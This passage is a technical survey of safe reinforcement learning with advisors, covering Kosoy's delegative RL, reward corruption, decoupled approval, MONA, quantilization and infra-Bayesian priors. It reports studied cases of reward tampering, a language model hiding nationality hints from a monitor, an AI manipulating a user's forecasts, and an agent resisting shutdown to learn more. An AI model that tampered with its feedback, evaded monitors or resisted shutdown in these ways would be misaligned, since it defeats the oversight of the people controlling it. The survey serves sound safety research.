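Other researchers have tried to make learning safe without an advisor who avoids corruption. Everitt and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a function that can distort the reward the agent sees in each state. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

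If there is no limit on how readings can be distorted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret. Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't guarantee low regret, even in a world without traps. Everitt and colleagues construct such worlds in which a Bayesian agent that knows its readings may be false still has an average regret of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states (0.99 with 100 states).

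The agent can succeed if it can learn each state's reward from other states. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from more than 2q states, or from one state known to be safe. With three corrupt states, observations from seven different states are enough, because at least four of them are correct. People's actions seldom provide this many cross-checks, since they mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away. Kosoy's agent learns to avoid corruption from advice given beforehand, so it doesn't need other sources to outvote the advisor.

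When cross-checks aren't available, an agent can choose at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of seeking the highest. In a small simulated world with one corrupt tile, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but truly earned about 0.01, while randomising agents truly earned between 0.67 and 0.77. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can also identify the corrupt states if their rewards stand out sharply enough.

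In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action the agent takes from the action it asks a supervisor to rate. In each round, the agent draws both independently from the same policy. The supervisor's rating takes the long-term consequences of the queried action into account, and the agent learns only from that rating.

Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that learns from ratings of its own actions sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time sees an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still has the higher one.

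Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could push around the blocks that recorded their feedback. The ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and scored an average of 1.0. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes and scored 13.4. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to 6% and raised the score to 13.7. An agent that could not tamper with its feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering was probably accidental.

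The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might inflate only its own rating, for example if it includes a persuasive message about itself. Their method also removes the incentive to tamper but gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering. If a single act of tampering disabled the supervisor permanently, the agent might still do it by accident while learning, whereas a DIRL agent would delegate first.

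In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) likewise train the agent on a supervisor's forecast of where each step will lead, and don't reward it for what happens later. They tested the method on a language model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to notice. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to give these hints.

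The hints came back when the approval score depended on how a fixed copy of the model would decide the application, so the supervisor's forecast must not depend on the actual outcome. An agent trained this way has no reason to prepare a later manipulation, but it can still gain by misleading the supervisor about its current step. It also can't learn a good plan if the supervisor doesn't see why the plan is good. Kosoy accepts a similar restriction for an agent with a conservative advisor.

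*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how human feedback can go wrong without any plan to raise the reward. If a language model's better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, people who choose the better answers will reinforce the promotion too. Nobody has to poison the data, and the model doesn't need to know that it is in training. Kosoy's definition wouldn't necessarily classify such an operator as corrupted, since neither the operator nor the channel has changed. If the operator's favourite answers are worse than others the model could have given, the operator was never β-rational, and the theorem doesn't apply.

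## Advisors who have beliefs about the world but do not know it

β-rationality measures the loss of an action in the true universe. An advisor who meets the condition therefore acts as if it knew how the world works, including which actions are traps. Kosoy calls this unrealistic, because any human operator is uncertain about the world. Two corollaries of the main theorem replace the advisor's knowledge with the advisor's beliefs.

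### Why the advisor has to know something

In the earlier example, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and a new action either gives 1 per round forever or is a trap. If neither the agent nor the advisor can tell in advance which world they are in, the advisor behaves the same way in both. But β-rationality practically forbids the new action in the world where it is a trap and requires it to be the advisor's favourite in the other, so the advisor can't be β-rational in both worlds.

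A cleverer agent can't get around this, because delegating to such an advisor gives it no information about which world it is in. It is no better off than a learner that has no advisor and faces two possible worlds that differ in which action is fatal. Kosoy concludes that what people know in advance limits the utility they can guarantee.

A designer can still ask the agent to do as well as anyone could with the designer's knowledge. In Kosoy's corollaries, the agent gets this knowledge from the advisor's choices.

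### Treating beliefs as a world

Suppose the advisor has a list of environments it considers possible, with a probability for each. Averaging these environments, weighted by their probabilities, gives a single mixture environment. Its prediction for the next observation is the average of the listed environments' predictions, weighted by how probable each environment is given everything seen so far.

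Suppose the advisor assigns 90% probability to a world where a warning light is green 80% of the time, and 10% to a world where it is green 20% of the time. Under the mixture of the two worlds, the probability of green is 74% in the first round. If the light is green, the first world becomes about 97% probable, and the probability of green rises to 78% in the second round.

Corollary 1 requires the advisor to be β-rational for this mixture and for the true reward function. The best policy in the mixture is the Bayes-optimal policy for the advisor's beliefs, which includes any experiments worth making. So the advisor may be wrong about the world, but it must weigh its own uncertainty almost perfectly, which few people could do. The corollary still allows for corruption, but the corruption must now be avoidable according to the advisor's beliefs. If the advisor assigns 10% probability to a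 world where corruption is inevitable, the condition fails.

Each of the agent's hypotheses now has two parts. The first describes an advisor's beliefs, reward function and behaviour, and the second describes the environment the agent is really in. The agent's prior must give every advisor on a countable list a positive probability. For each of these advisors, the agent must assign every environment the same probability as that advisor does.

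This last requirement is called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. The agent's prior must treat the advisor as calibrated, but the advisor's actual forecasts can be worse. Under this requirement, an agent that knew for certain which advisor it had would start with exactly that advisor's beliefs about the environment.

By Corollary 1, under these conditions, as the horizon grows, a Bayes-optimal agent's average expected utility approaches the highest that any policy could reach. The average is taken over the environments, weighted by the advisor's probabilities. This holds for every advisor on the list, although the agent doesn't know at first which one it has.

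The proof treats each mixture, together with its reward function, as one universe. The advisor is β-rational in that universe, so by the main theorem the class of these universes is learnable. A policy's expected utility in a mixture is the weighted average of its expected utilities in the mixture's environments. Because of calibration, the agent's prior gives those environments the same relative weights. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for its own prior is therefore also Bayes-optimal for a prior over the mixtures, and Proposition 1 applies. With other weights, the agent would plan for a different mixture, in which the advisor might not be β-rational.

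### One trap in ten

Suppose the advisor is 90% sure that the new action yields a reward of 1 forever and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a trap. By the advisor's beliefs, the new action is worth 0.9 and the familiar one 0.5. The agent doesn't know the advisor's beliefs at first, and considers it possible that the advisor is instead 90% sure the new action is a trap.

Let the horizon be a million rounds and β = t. An advisor who believes the new action is better expects to lose only 0.4 of one round's reward by waiting a round to take it. It may therefore take the familiar action up to e^(−0.4), or about 67%, as often as the new one, so it still takes the new action in at least 60% of delegated rounds. An advisor with the opposite belief would expect to lose 0.4 of the total reward by taking the new action and would almost never take it, so a few delegations are enough to tell the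 two advisors apart.

In this simple case, the advisor will probably take the new action first. If similar choices had come up before, the agent could have learned the advisor's beliefs from them and taken the action itself. Either way, if the advisor's probabilities are right, the action has a 90% chance of giving a reward of 1 from then on and a 10% chance of leading to a trap.

| Policy | Value if the action is good | Value if it is a trap | Average by the advisor's beliefs |
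|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the new action | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Know the truth in advance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

No policy available to the agent averages more than 0.9, so the agent fully meets the guarantee, even in the trapped world, where its regret is 0.5. Corollary 1 makes the agent as good as the advisor's judgement allows, but does not guarantee that the agent is safe.

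An advisor who was only 51% sure that the new action was good would also prefer it, and a patient enough agent would then end up trapped in 49 worlds out of 100. If the advisor gave a 60% chance to a trap, the agent would keep to the familiar action, even in the 40 worlds out of 100 where the new one is good. The agent therefore still risks one of the two errors that a lone Bayesian agent can make, and the advisor's beliefs determine which.

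The acceptable risk also depends on the reward function. If the familiar action were worth 0.99, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure before giving it up. The agent would be very cautious if its operator regarded ordinary life as nearly as good as anything the agent could bring about, and a trap as the end of ordinary life.

Overconfidence is more dangerous because the agent has no defence against it. Suppose actions the advisor calls 90% safe turn out well only 40% of the time. Taking them is worth 0.4 on average, less than the familiar action. The agent takes them anyway because its prior treats the advisor as calibrated, and by the time it has evidence against the advisor, it may be in the trap. The designer could correct for overconfidence in the prior, but that would violate the calibration condition, and Corollary 1 would no longer apply.

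### What the agent can find out for itself

Corollary 2 gives a stronger guarantee when the advisor's uncertainty does not involve traps. Each environment the advisor considers possible, paired with the advisor's reward function, is a universe. If these universes form a learnable class, the agent's regret goes to 0 in every one of them. The agent then approaches the true optimum if the advisor gave the real world positive probability.

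Suppose an agent chooses between two delivery routes and the goal is to arrive on time. The usual route is on time in 50% of cases. The other is on time in either 30% or 90% of cases, and the advisor is 95% sure that it is 30%. Fifty trial runs would show which figure is right, since about 15 would arrive on time at the lower rate and about 45 at the higher. If the advisor is right, the trial causes about ten extra late deliveries. If the advisor is wrong, switching to the better route makes about 400,000 more deliveries on time over a horizon of a million. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is about 20,000 deliveries, so the trial is well worth running by the advisor's own beliefs.

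The agent sees when each delivery arrives, but it doesn't see a reward. Once it has learned from the advisor's choices that punctuality is the goal, it can judge the trial for itself. It ends up on the better route even if the advisor was 95% sure that the other route was better.

By Corollary 1, the agent is nearly Bayes-optimal for the advisor's beliefs, so the proof can apply the argument for Proposition 1 to those beliefs. As before, an improbable world takes longer to learn. If the advisor assigns the true world a probability of one in a million, the agent learns enormously more slowly, but it still learns.

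Corollary 2 does not cover the example with the trap, because the example's two worlds do not form a learnable class. So the advisor mainly needs sound beliefs about the mistakes that can't be undone.

### Safe eventually, or safe from the start

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen asked whether designers can aim for more than an agent that becomes safe in the long run. He had proved, under some assumptions, that one agent does become safe in the long run, but he wanted an agent that is safe for its whole lifetime.

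Cohen argues that this is hard even if somebody has built an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. Such an agent could learn almost any values, depending on what it observed, so some sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they would flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. So nobody can say that the agent is safe with probability 1.

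The proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner should be able to handle, so the agent is presumably still safe asymptotically. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. The example was meant to make designers say what they are trying to prove.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning, the later variant in which the agent sees its reward, is safe "not just asymptotically". Its regret bound counts early disasters as well as late ones, whereas an asymptotic guarantee allows any number of disasters before the agent becomes safe. If the expected regret is at most 0.01, for example, the chance of a mistake that loses half of the total utility is at most 2%.

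This answers Cohen's question about what to aim for, but it doesn't refute the argument about cosmic rays, because a regret bound still permits a small chance of catastrophe and holds only if the agent runs as designed. Another commenter suggested a similar target, a bound on the probability that the agent is still far from optimal after a given time. They expected this to be attainable in MDPs but probably not in general environments.

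Kosoy thought that one could go beyond MDPs by assuming that the advisor never strays too far from the best course, measured by how long it would take to get back. One objection was that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. The assumption would then hold approximately, and so would the guarantee.

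In the same discussion, a commenter suspected that all the safety came from letting the agent do only what it had already seen a person do in the same situation. Kosoy replied that the agent generalises, so it may take an action it has never seen if it is confident enough that the advisor could take it. It needs more confidence when its horizon is longer. Kosoy also suggested judging the advisor by its own beliefs instead of by the true environment, as in Corollary 1. Building such an agent would then be the best available strategy from the advisor's point of view. This is difficult in the later variant, which requires an MDP, because a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP in the same states. The mixture's next observation depends on what earlier observations revealed.

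### Plans that the advisor doesn't understand

A reader of Kosoy's 2018 research agenda questioned whether a suitable advisor could exist. The advisor would have to understand much of an advanced agent's reasoning, including its model of the world, to know which of the agent's actions are catastrophic. The reader asked whether Kosoy had in mind a way to make the agent transparent or to build up a more capable advisor step by step.

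Kosoy answered by distinguishing an advisor who works alone from one who takes over from the agent halfway through. A person acts on thoughts as well as on visible events. An agent might imitate a person's actions perfectly without recording the reasoning behind them, so the real person could not pick up where the agent left off. An advisor who is sensible when working alone may therefore not be sensible when working with the agent. Kosoy considered this a real problem and proposed the diary described earlier, in which the advisor and the agent both record their reasoning.

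The reader thought this addressed only part of the problem. The agent might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the advisor might not understand reactors. If the agent first had to explain the plan in the diary, that would amount to transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in not needing a separate technique for transparency, since it would follow from limiting the agent to what the advisor might do.

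Corollary 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. An advisor who finds a half-built reactor may act rationally on their beliefs about it, for instance by walking away. If an unattended reactor is dangerous and the advisor doesn't know this, the agent learns to walk away too.

### Letting the operator's forecasts guide the agent

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a scheme that requires less of the operator. It starts from what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, worse than if the user had carried on alone.

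The formal version defines the shortfall in each universe as the amount by which the AI's expected result falls below the user's, or 0 if the AI does better. The average shortfall over the AI's prior must stay below a small limit, no matter when the result is measured. Gains in one universe can't make up for losses in another. An AI that improves the result by 0.3 in half of the universes and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half improves it by 0.1 on average, but its average shortfall is 0.05.

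An AI that always delegates meets the principle trivially. To do better, Kosoy's scheme has the user keep reporting, while working on some task, how likely they are to have succeeded or failed after an hour, a day, a year and so on if they continue alone. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how the user's forecasts change afterwards. If it then simply did whatever led to the most optimistic forecast, it might deceive or drug the user, because that could be the best way to get such a forecast.

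The AI therefore uses quantilization, which means choosing at random among the best few per cent of the things the user might do, instead of searching for the very best. If the user alone has a probability ε of ending up corrupted, choosing from the top fraction φ raises this to at most ε/φ. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a user who is 99% sure of not failing within the next hour. If the user is well calibrated, their own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster in that hour. An AI that draws five courses of action from its model of the user and takes the most promising one raises this limit to 5%. The AI goes ahead only if the expected improvement in the other cases outweighs the added risk. After an hour, it can repeat the process.

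The short interval matters because people want help with tasks at which they would probably fail. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of succeeding within ten years, and a 3% chance of being corrupted and wrongly reporting success. If the AI chose ten-year plans by the user's final report, three out of four reported successes would be false. Corruption is much less likely over the next hour, so a better forecast at the end of that hour probably reflects real progress.

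One commenter worried that repeated selection would let a much cleverer AI steer towards a goal of its own through steps that each looked harmless. Kosoy replied that the AI has no long-term goal in this scheme, because in each step it aims only at the user's forecast at the end of that step. The same commenter pointed out that people misjudge many of the best moves in chess. Kosoy accepted that the AI would play worse than one without such limits, but said it would still play much better than the user, because it would keep reaching positions that the user recognises as good but would need luck to reach.

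The scheme still needs a user whose forecasts are well calibrated, especially about failure in the near future. This is a weaker assumption than DIRL's, which is that the user's favourite action is the best one. Kosoy describes the requirement as part of a deliberate method of starting with generous assumptions about people and then weakening them.

Byrnes thought the scheme sets the AI a good objective. The AI has to predict what the user would do and how the user would later judge the result. If both predictions are accurate or nearly so, the AI's help is little riskier than the user working alone. Byrnes doubted that anyone could safely build an AI that predicts so well. The AI could not foresee where a researcher's new idea will lead unless it could come up with such ideas itself. Byrnes expected this to require a system that actively pursues better understanding, and such a system might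 decide that it could learn more if nobody were able to switch it off.

A proof that the predictions are accurate would then have to address this danger directly, and Byrnes suspected that regret bounds overlook it. Kosoy replied by comparing regret bounds to proofs in cryptography, which cover every attack possible under their assumptions without listing any. Kosoy agreed that the AI must be able to direct its own thinking, and was trying to formalise this, but disagreed that a Bayesian learner cannot have hidden goals, since malign hypotheses in its prior can introduce them.

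## What the agent's prior must contain

Kosoy's theorem about DIRL covers only the universes and advisors among the agent's hypotheses. One hypothesis must combine the true environment, the true reward function and the advisor's true behaviour, and it must have positive prior probability. Learning theorists call this condition realizability.

β-rationality allows an advisor a wide range of behaviour, but each hypothesis in the prior specifies one exact set of probabilities for the advisor's actions, and the true set must be among them. If the advisor takes the best action in 52% of rounds, and the prior contains only advisors who take it in 51% or 53%, the theorem doesn't apply. An error this small would probably do little harm, but other errors can be catastrophic.

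### Telling goals from mistakes

The prior must include an assumption about the advisor's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an agent can't work this out from the advisor's behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, such as the planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward is. So even knowing what a person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

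Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the person's behaviour. The person may have no preferences and behave this way regardless, may want only to do exactly what they do, or may hate doing exactly that and always choose what they hate most. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, each of these explanations takes only a few more instructions than a description of the behaviour itself.

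Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that reverses both the reward function and the planner. This counterpart predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer, so the agent can't use simplicity to tell the person's goals from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that any realistic explanation is far more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

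An agent therefore needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational, which no observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and β-rationality is one. It excludes the advisor who always does what they hate, because that advisor's favourite action isn't optimal. It allows the other two absurd explanations, but they are harmless because the advisor's favourite action is optimal under both, so the agent can safely take it.

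People often make assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that allows for temptation, meaning that a person may overvalue whatever is close at hand. In one test, someone ate at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. If the choices are merely noisy, this person prefers donuts, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. In a related experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips to the café and then a walk that set out towards it but ended at the donut shop. They rated temptation highest as an explanation for that walk.

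A DIRL agent whose hypotheses contain only β-rational advisors would settle on donuts.

### A habit stronger than the preference

In the example with a fatal, a useless and a good button, at a horizon of a million and β = t^(3/4), the condition requires the advisor to press the good button only about 3% more often than the useless one. A small bias can outweigh this preference. If the advisor also has a habit, perhaps because of where the buttons are, that makes it press the useless button 5% more often than it otherwise would, the useless button gets 50.4% of the presses and the good one 49.6%, while the advisor still avoids the fatal button.

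If the agent delegates 40,000 times and then repeats the most frequent action, the useless button leads by 343 presses on average, with a standard deviation of 200, so the agent picks it in about 96% of runs. With a lead of 343, an agent whose hypotheses include only the 3% preference puts the odds at more than 50,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong button. It presses that button forever, and no reward signal corrects it. Its utility is about 0.02, all from the rounds it delegated, while the advisor alone would have got about 0.5. The agent improves on a β-rational advisor by turning the advisor's slight preference into a fixed rule, but it also turns a slight bias into a fixed rule.

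A longer horizon makes this worse under the rule from Lemma A. At a horizon of a trillion, the condition requires a preference of only 0.1%, but the habit may still be 5%. The chance of settling on the useless button rises from 61% at a horizon of a million to almost 100% at a trillion. For a β-rational advisor, it falls from 31% to 10% over the same range.

Adding the habit to the prior wouldn't be enough unless the designer knew about the habit in advance. An advisor with no habit and a β of about 17,200 could press the buttons in exactly the same proportions if the popular button were the good one. An agent that considers both explanations equally likely can't learn which is true, and no policy gets more than half of the attainable reward on average.

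A stronger preference helps. If β = t, as for the softmax advisor described earlier, the advisor presses the good button at least 2.7 times as often as the useless one, and a 5% habit changes nothing. The risk is with advisors who only just meet the theorem's condition.

### How small errors become large ones

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies such errors in general, for a learner that assumes one model of how a person's rewards lead to behaviour while the person follows another. The paper scores the error from 0, if the inferred reward function ranks all policies correctly, to 1, if it ranks them in reverse. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, the error is sure to stay small only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational agent with a slightly different reward function.

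Few real errors are of this kind. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour may differ even slightly from the model's prediction. This is because people with opposite preferences behave almost identically when those preferences are slight, as when one person slightly prefers the left of the two harmless buttons and another slightly prefers the right.

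An error in the assumed discount factor can also do great damage. Suppose a learner believes that a person discounts by 0.99 per round, and sees the person enter a room that they must leave one round later. One reward function that fits this behavior gives −989 for entering and 1,000 for leaving. With the learner's assumed discount factor, the visit is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 989 = 1. If the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the same reward function makes the visit worth 0.98 × 1,000 − 989 = −9, so a machine that pursued it with that discount factor would stay out of the room. Skalse and Abate show that an error of at least 0.5 is possible however close the two discount factors are, and that the same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions change the state. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

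A wrong value of β is harmless if the advisor is Boltzmann-rational. For example, if the advisor presses the good button 10% more often than the useless one, but every hypothesis in the agent's prior assumes a difference of 3%, the agent still learns which button is good.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set might avoid some of them. A DIRL agent's prior restricts the set in this way, but this helps only if the prior includes the true reward function. Their measure is also stricter than the agent needs, since it compares the ranking of all policies and the agent has to find only one good policy.

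### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

The true environment can be missing from the prior too. In the three-button example, the buttons keep their roles under every hypothesis. Suppose someone rewires the machine after 10,000 rounds, so that the good button becomes the fatal one. An agent using Lemma A's rule has usually stopped delegating by then, and that button is safe under all its remaining hypotheses, so it doesn't ask the advisor, who may have noticed the rewiring.

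A larger prior would cover this case, but no prior can cover everything. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that a complete description of the real world would have to include the computer that runs the agent.

An agent that learns a broad class of environments can still behave badly just outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives counterexamples. Suppose that action A has a loss of 1, action B has a loss of 0, and under every hypothesis each observation depends only on the latest action and chance. An agent takes A for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and B ever after. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes A about twice on average. Its regret therefore goes to 0 under every hypothesis. But in an environment outside this class where the observations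 always alternate, the agent takes A forever.

This agent is contrived, but a Bayes-optimal one can also fail. Suppose its prior favours worlds where the observations spell out messages in Morse code and the promises in those messages are true. The real observations spell out a promise that if the agent keeps taking the action that loses reward until a certain round, a long run of good observations will follow. All its other hypotheses make such a message extremely improbable, so the agent believes it and keeps taking the action. The good observations never come, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. The agent may continue this way for a fixed share of its horizon, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

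### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and the mathematician Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, requires less of the prior. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis that every odd bit of an endless sequence is 0 contains all distributions with this property, whatever they imply about the even bits. The prior then only needs to include a set that contains the true distribution. Scientific laws are similar, since we accept the conservation of energy even though it doesn't give the half-life of tritium.

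The agent has no probabilities for the members of a set, so it judges each policy by the member under which that policy does worst. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4.

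*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves the theory's most general regret bounds so far. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and its choice may depend on the agent's past behaviour. Regret is the shortfall from the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. For tasks divided into T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the paper's algorithm has regret of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

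The algorithm forecasts by running a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If a hypothesis is true and the odds contradict it, its bettor makes a profit on average. But a bettor who starts with a share of 1/(2N), where N is the number of hypotheses, can multiply that share by at most 2N. This limits the market's total error to about ln(2N/δ), with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12, however long the agent runs. This limit resembles the entropy budget that limits delegation in Lemma A.

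A hypothesis such as "the advisor is β-rational for this reward function" would also be a natural set of distributions and would remove the need for exact probabilities. But Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent knows its reward function and that every episode starts afresh, so their bounds don't cover an agent that must learn its reward from an advisor, or a trap that outlasts an episode.

A worst-case guarantee also allows an agent to do worse than it could have when the environment is better than the worst case. If the true hypothesis guarantees 0.4 and the agent could get 0.8, an agent that gets 0.5 has no regret by this definition. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that hot stoves burn, but then has so much unexplained good luck that none of its hypotheses fits. The theory then allows it to touch the stove.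 The remedy is to include hypotheses in the prior that account for most of the luck.

Approximate hypotheses can be enough. Suppose the observations are 1 at every position not divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and 0 elsewhere, and that each 1 lowers the agent's reward. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence, so an ordinary learner can have a policy that goes wrong whenever the sequence appears. An infra-Bayesian agent might have the hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0 and anything may happen elsewhere. The worst case this seems to allow is a 1 at all the other positions, which are 67% of the total, while the actual sequence has a 1 at 61%. But if the agent responded to the actual sequence with a harmful action in every round, it would lose more reward than it would from 1s at another 6 percentage points of the positions. An agent with low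 regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have such a flaw. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* still calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", because nobody knows which collection of hypotheses would be broad enough for the real world.

Aryal and colleagues ran the first working infra-Bayesian learner on problems with a single state. In one of them, the better of two slot machines might be a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds had the trap and an ordinary Bayesian agent put its probability at 1%, that agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct prior, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better machine in almost every round, and its median regret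 was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Judging by the worst case protects an agent whose prior makes traps too unlikely, but it brings back the excessive caution that DIRL uses an advisor to prevent.

### How much weight the truth has

The theorem holds however low a probability the prior gives the true hypothesis, but the agent may need a very long horizon. Under Lemma A's rule, a hypothesis with prior probability w requires a horizon of more than 1/w³ rounds.

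A common choice is a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the true hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, it is about 1,000 times less probable and the required horizon is about a billion times longer. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that a realistic description of a person is very long, this prior gives the true hypothesis about the advisor very little weight.

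Kosoy was also concerned about hypotheses that favour an adversary. The prior may include worlds where somebody hostile controls what the agent observes. Such a hypothesis can make the same predictions as the true one until a decisive moment, so observations don't count against it before then. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack, because the adversary doesn't have to exist or do anything in the agent's own world, as long as the agent takes the possibility seriously.

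Kosoy believed that DIRL offers some protection, since a skewed prior can only delay learning in a learnable class. But the delay can be long. If hostile hypotheses take up nine tenths of the prior and reduce the true hypothesis's probability from 1% to 0.1%, the horizon required under Lemma A's rule rises from a million rounds to a billion. At a shorter horizon, the agent discards the true hypothesis at the start and may act on a hostile one without asking the advisor. Kosoy left it to future work to bound the damage an adversary could do with a given share of the prior.

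### The cost of the calculation

A larger prior is more likely to contain the truth, but using it takes more computation. Evans and colleagues calculated their posterior exactly, by putting each unknown quantity on a grid and trying every combination of values. Their model has utilities for each restaurant, a discount rate, a noise level and the person's beliefs. With nine such quantities and ten values for each, there would be a billion combinations, and for each one the program would have to compute how a person with those characteristics would plan a walk.

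DIRL's hypotheses are harder to handle, because the value of an action may depend on the whole history. With three actions and two observations, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible histories of 20 rounds. Infra-Bayesian agents face a similar problem. Aryal and colleagues kept theirs manageable by storing only the extreme points of each set. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy sees no reason to think infra-Bayesianism is less tractable than other ways of handling non-realizability, and notes that it has efficient algorithms in some simple cases.

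Practical algorithms with low regret exist for many classes of environment where the Bayes-optimal policy is too hard to compute. But an agent with low regret under all its hypotheses can still fail in a simple world outside them, as the agent that was fooled by alternating observations did.

In a reply printed in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says that the theory involves no strong claim about how a future system will calculate. A Bayesian regret bound is a standard for judging algorithms, and an algorithm can meet it without computing a posterior. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience. Several later agents that ask a mentor for help also don't compute a posterior.

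## A weaker advisor when the agent can see its reward

A DIRL advisor has to prefer the best action because the agent has no other evidence about its reward. In October 2017, Kosoy relaxed this condition for agents that can see their reward and called the new setting delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). A 2019 paper works out the bounds in more detail.

DRL uses the weaker condition, but it covers only finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, and their earlier history matters only through the current state. In Kosoy's 2019 paper, the agent sees every state and knows its reward, so it only has to learn how actions change the state and how the advisor behaves. In the slightly more general 2017 version, the agent sees observations, and each hypothesis includes a rule for working out the state from the history.

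### What a sane advisor may do

DRL classifies errors by how the fraction of attainable value they lose changes as the horizon grows. If a reward of 1 per round is available, a detour of 500 rounds loses 0.05% of the attainable value at a horizon of a million rounds and 0.00005% at a billion. An action with a 1% chance of leading to a trap loses about 1% at every horizon. An action is safe if the fraction it loses goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, as it does for the detour.

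Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. It takes only safe actions.
2. With a probability of more than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

With ε = 0.1, the advisor can waste almost nine rounds out of ten, and the action it takes most often can be useless. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy suggested relaxing the second condition further. The advisor would sometimes take an action that is merely good enough, and the agent would do nearly as well as the best policy that uses only such actions.

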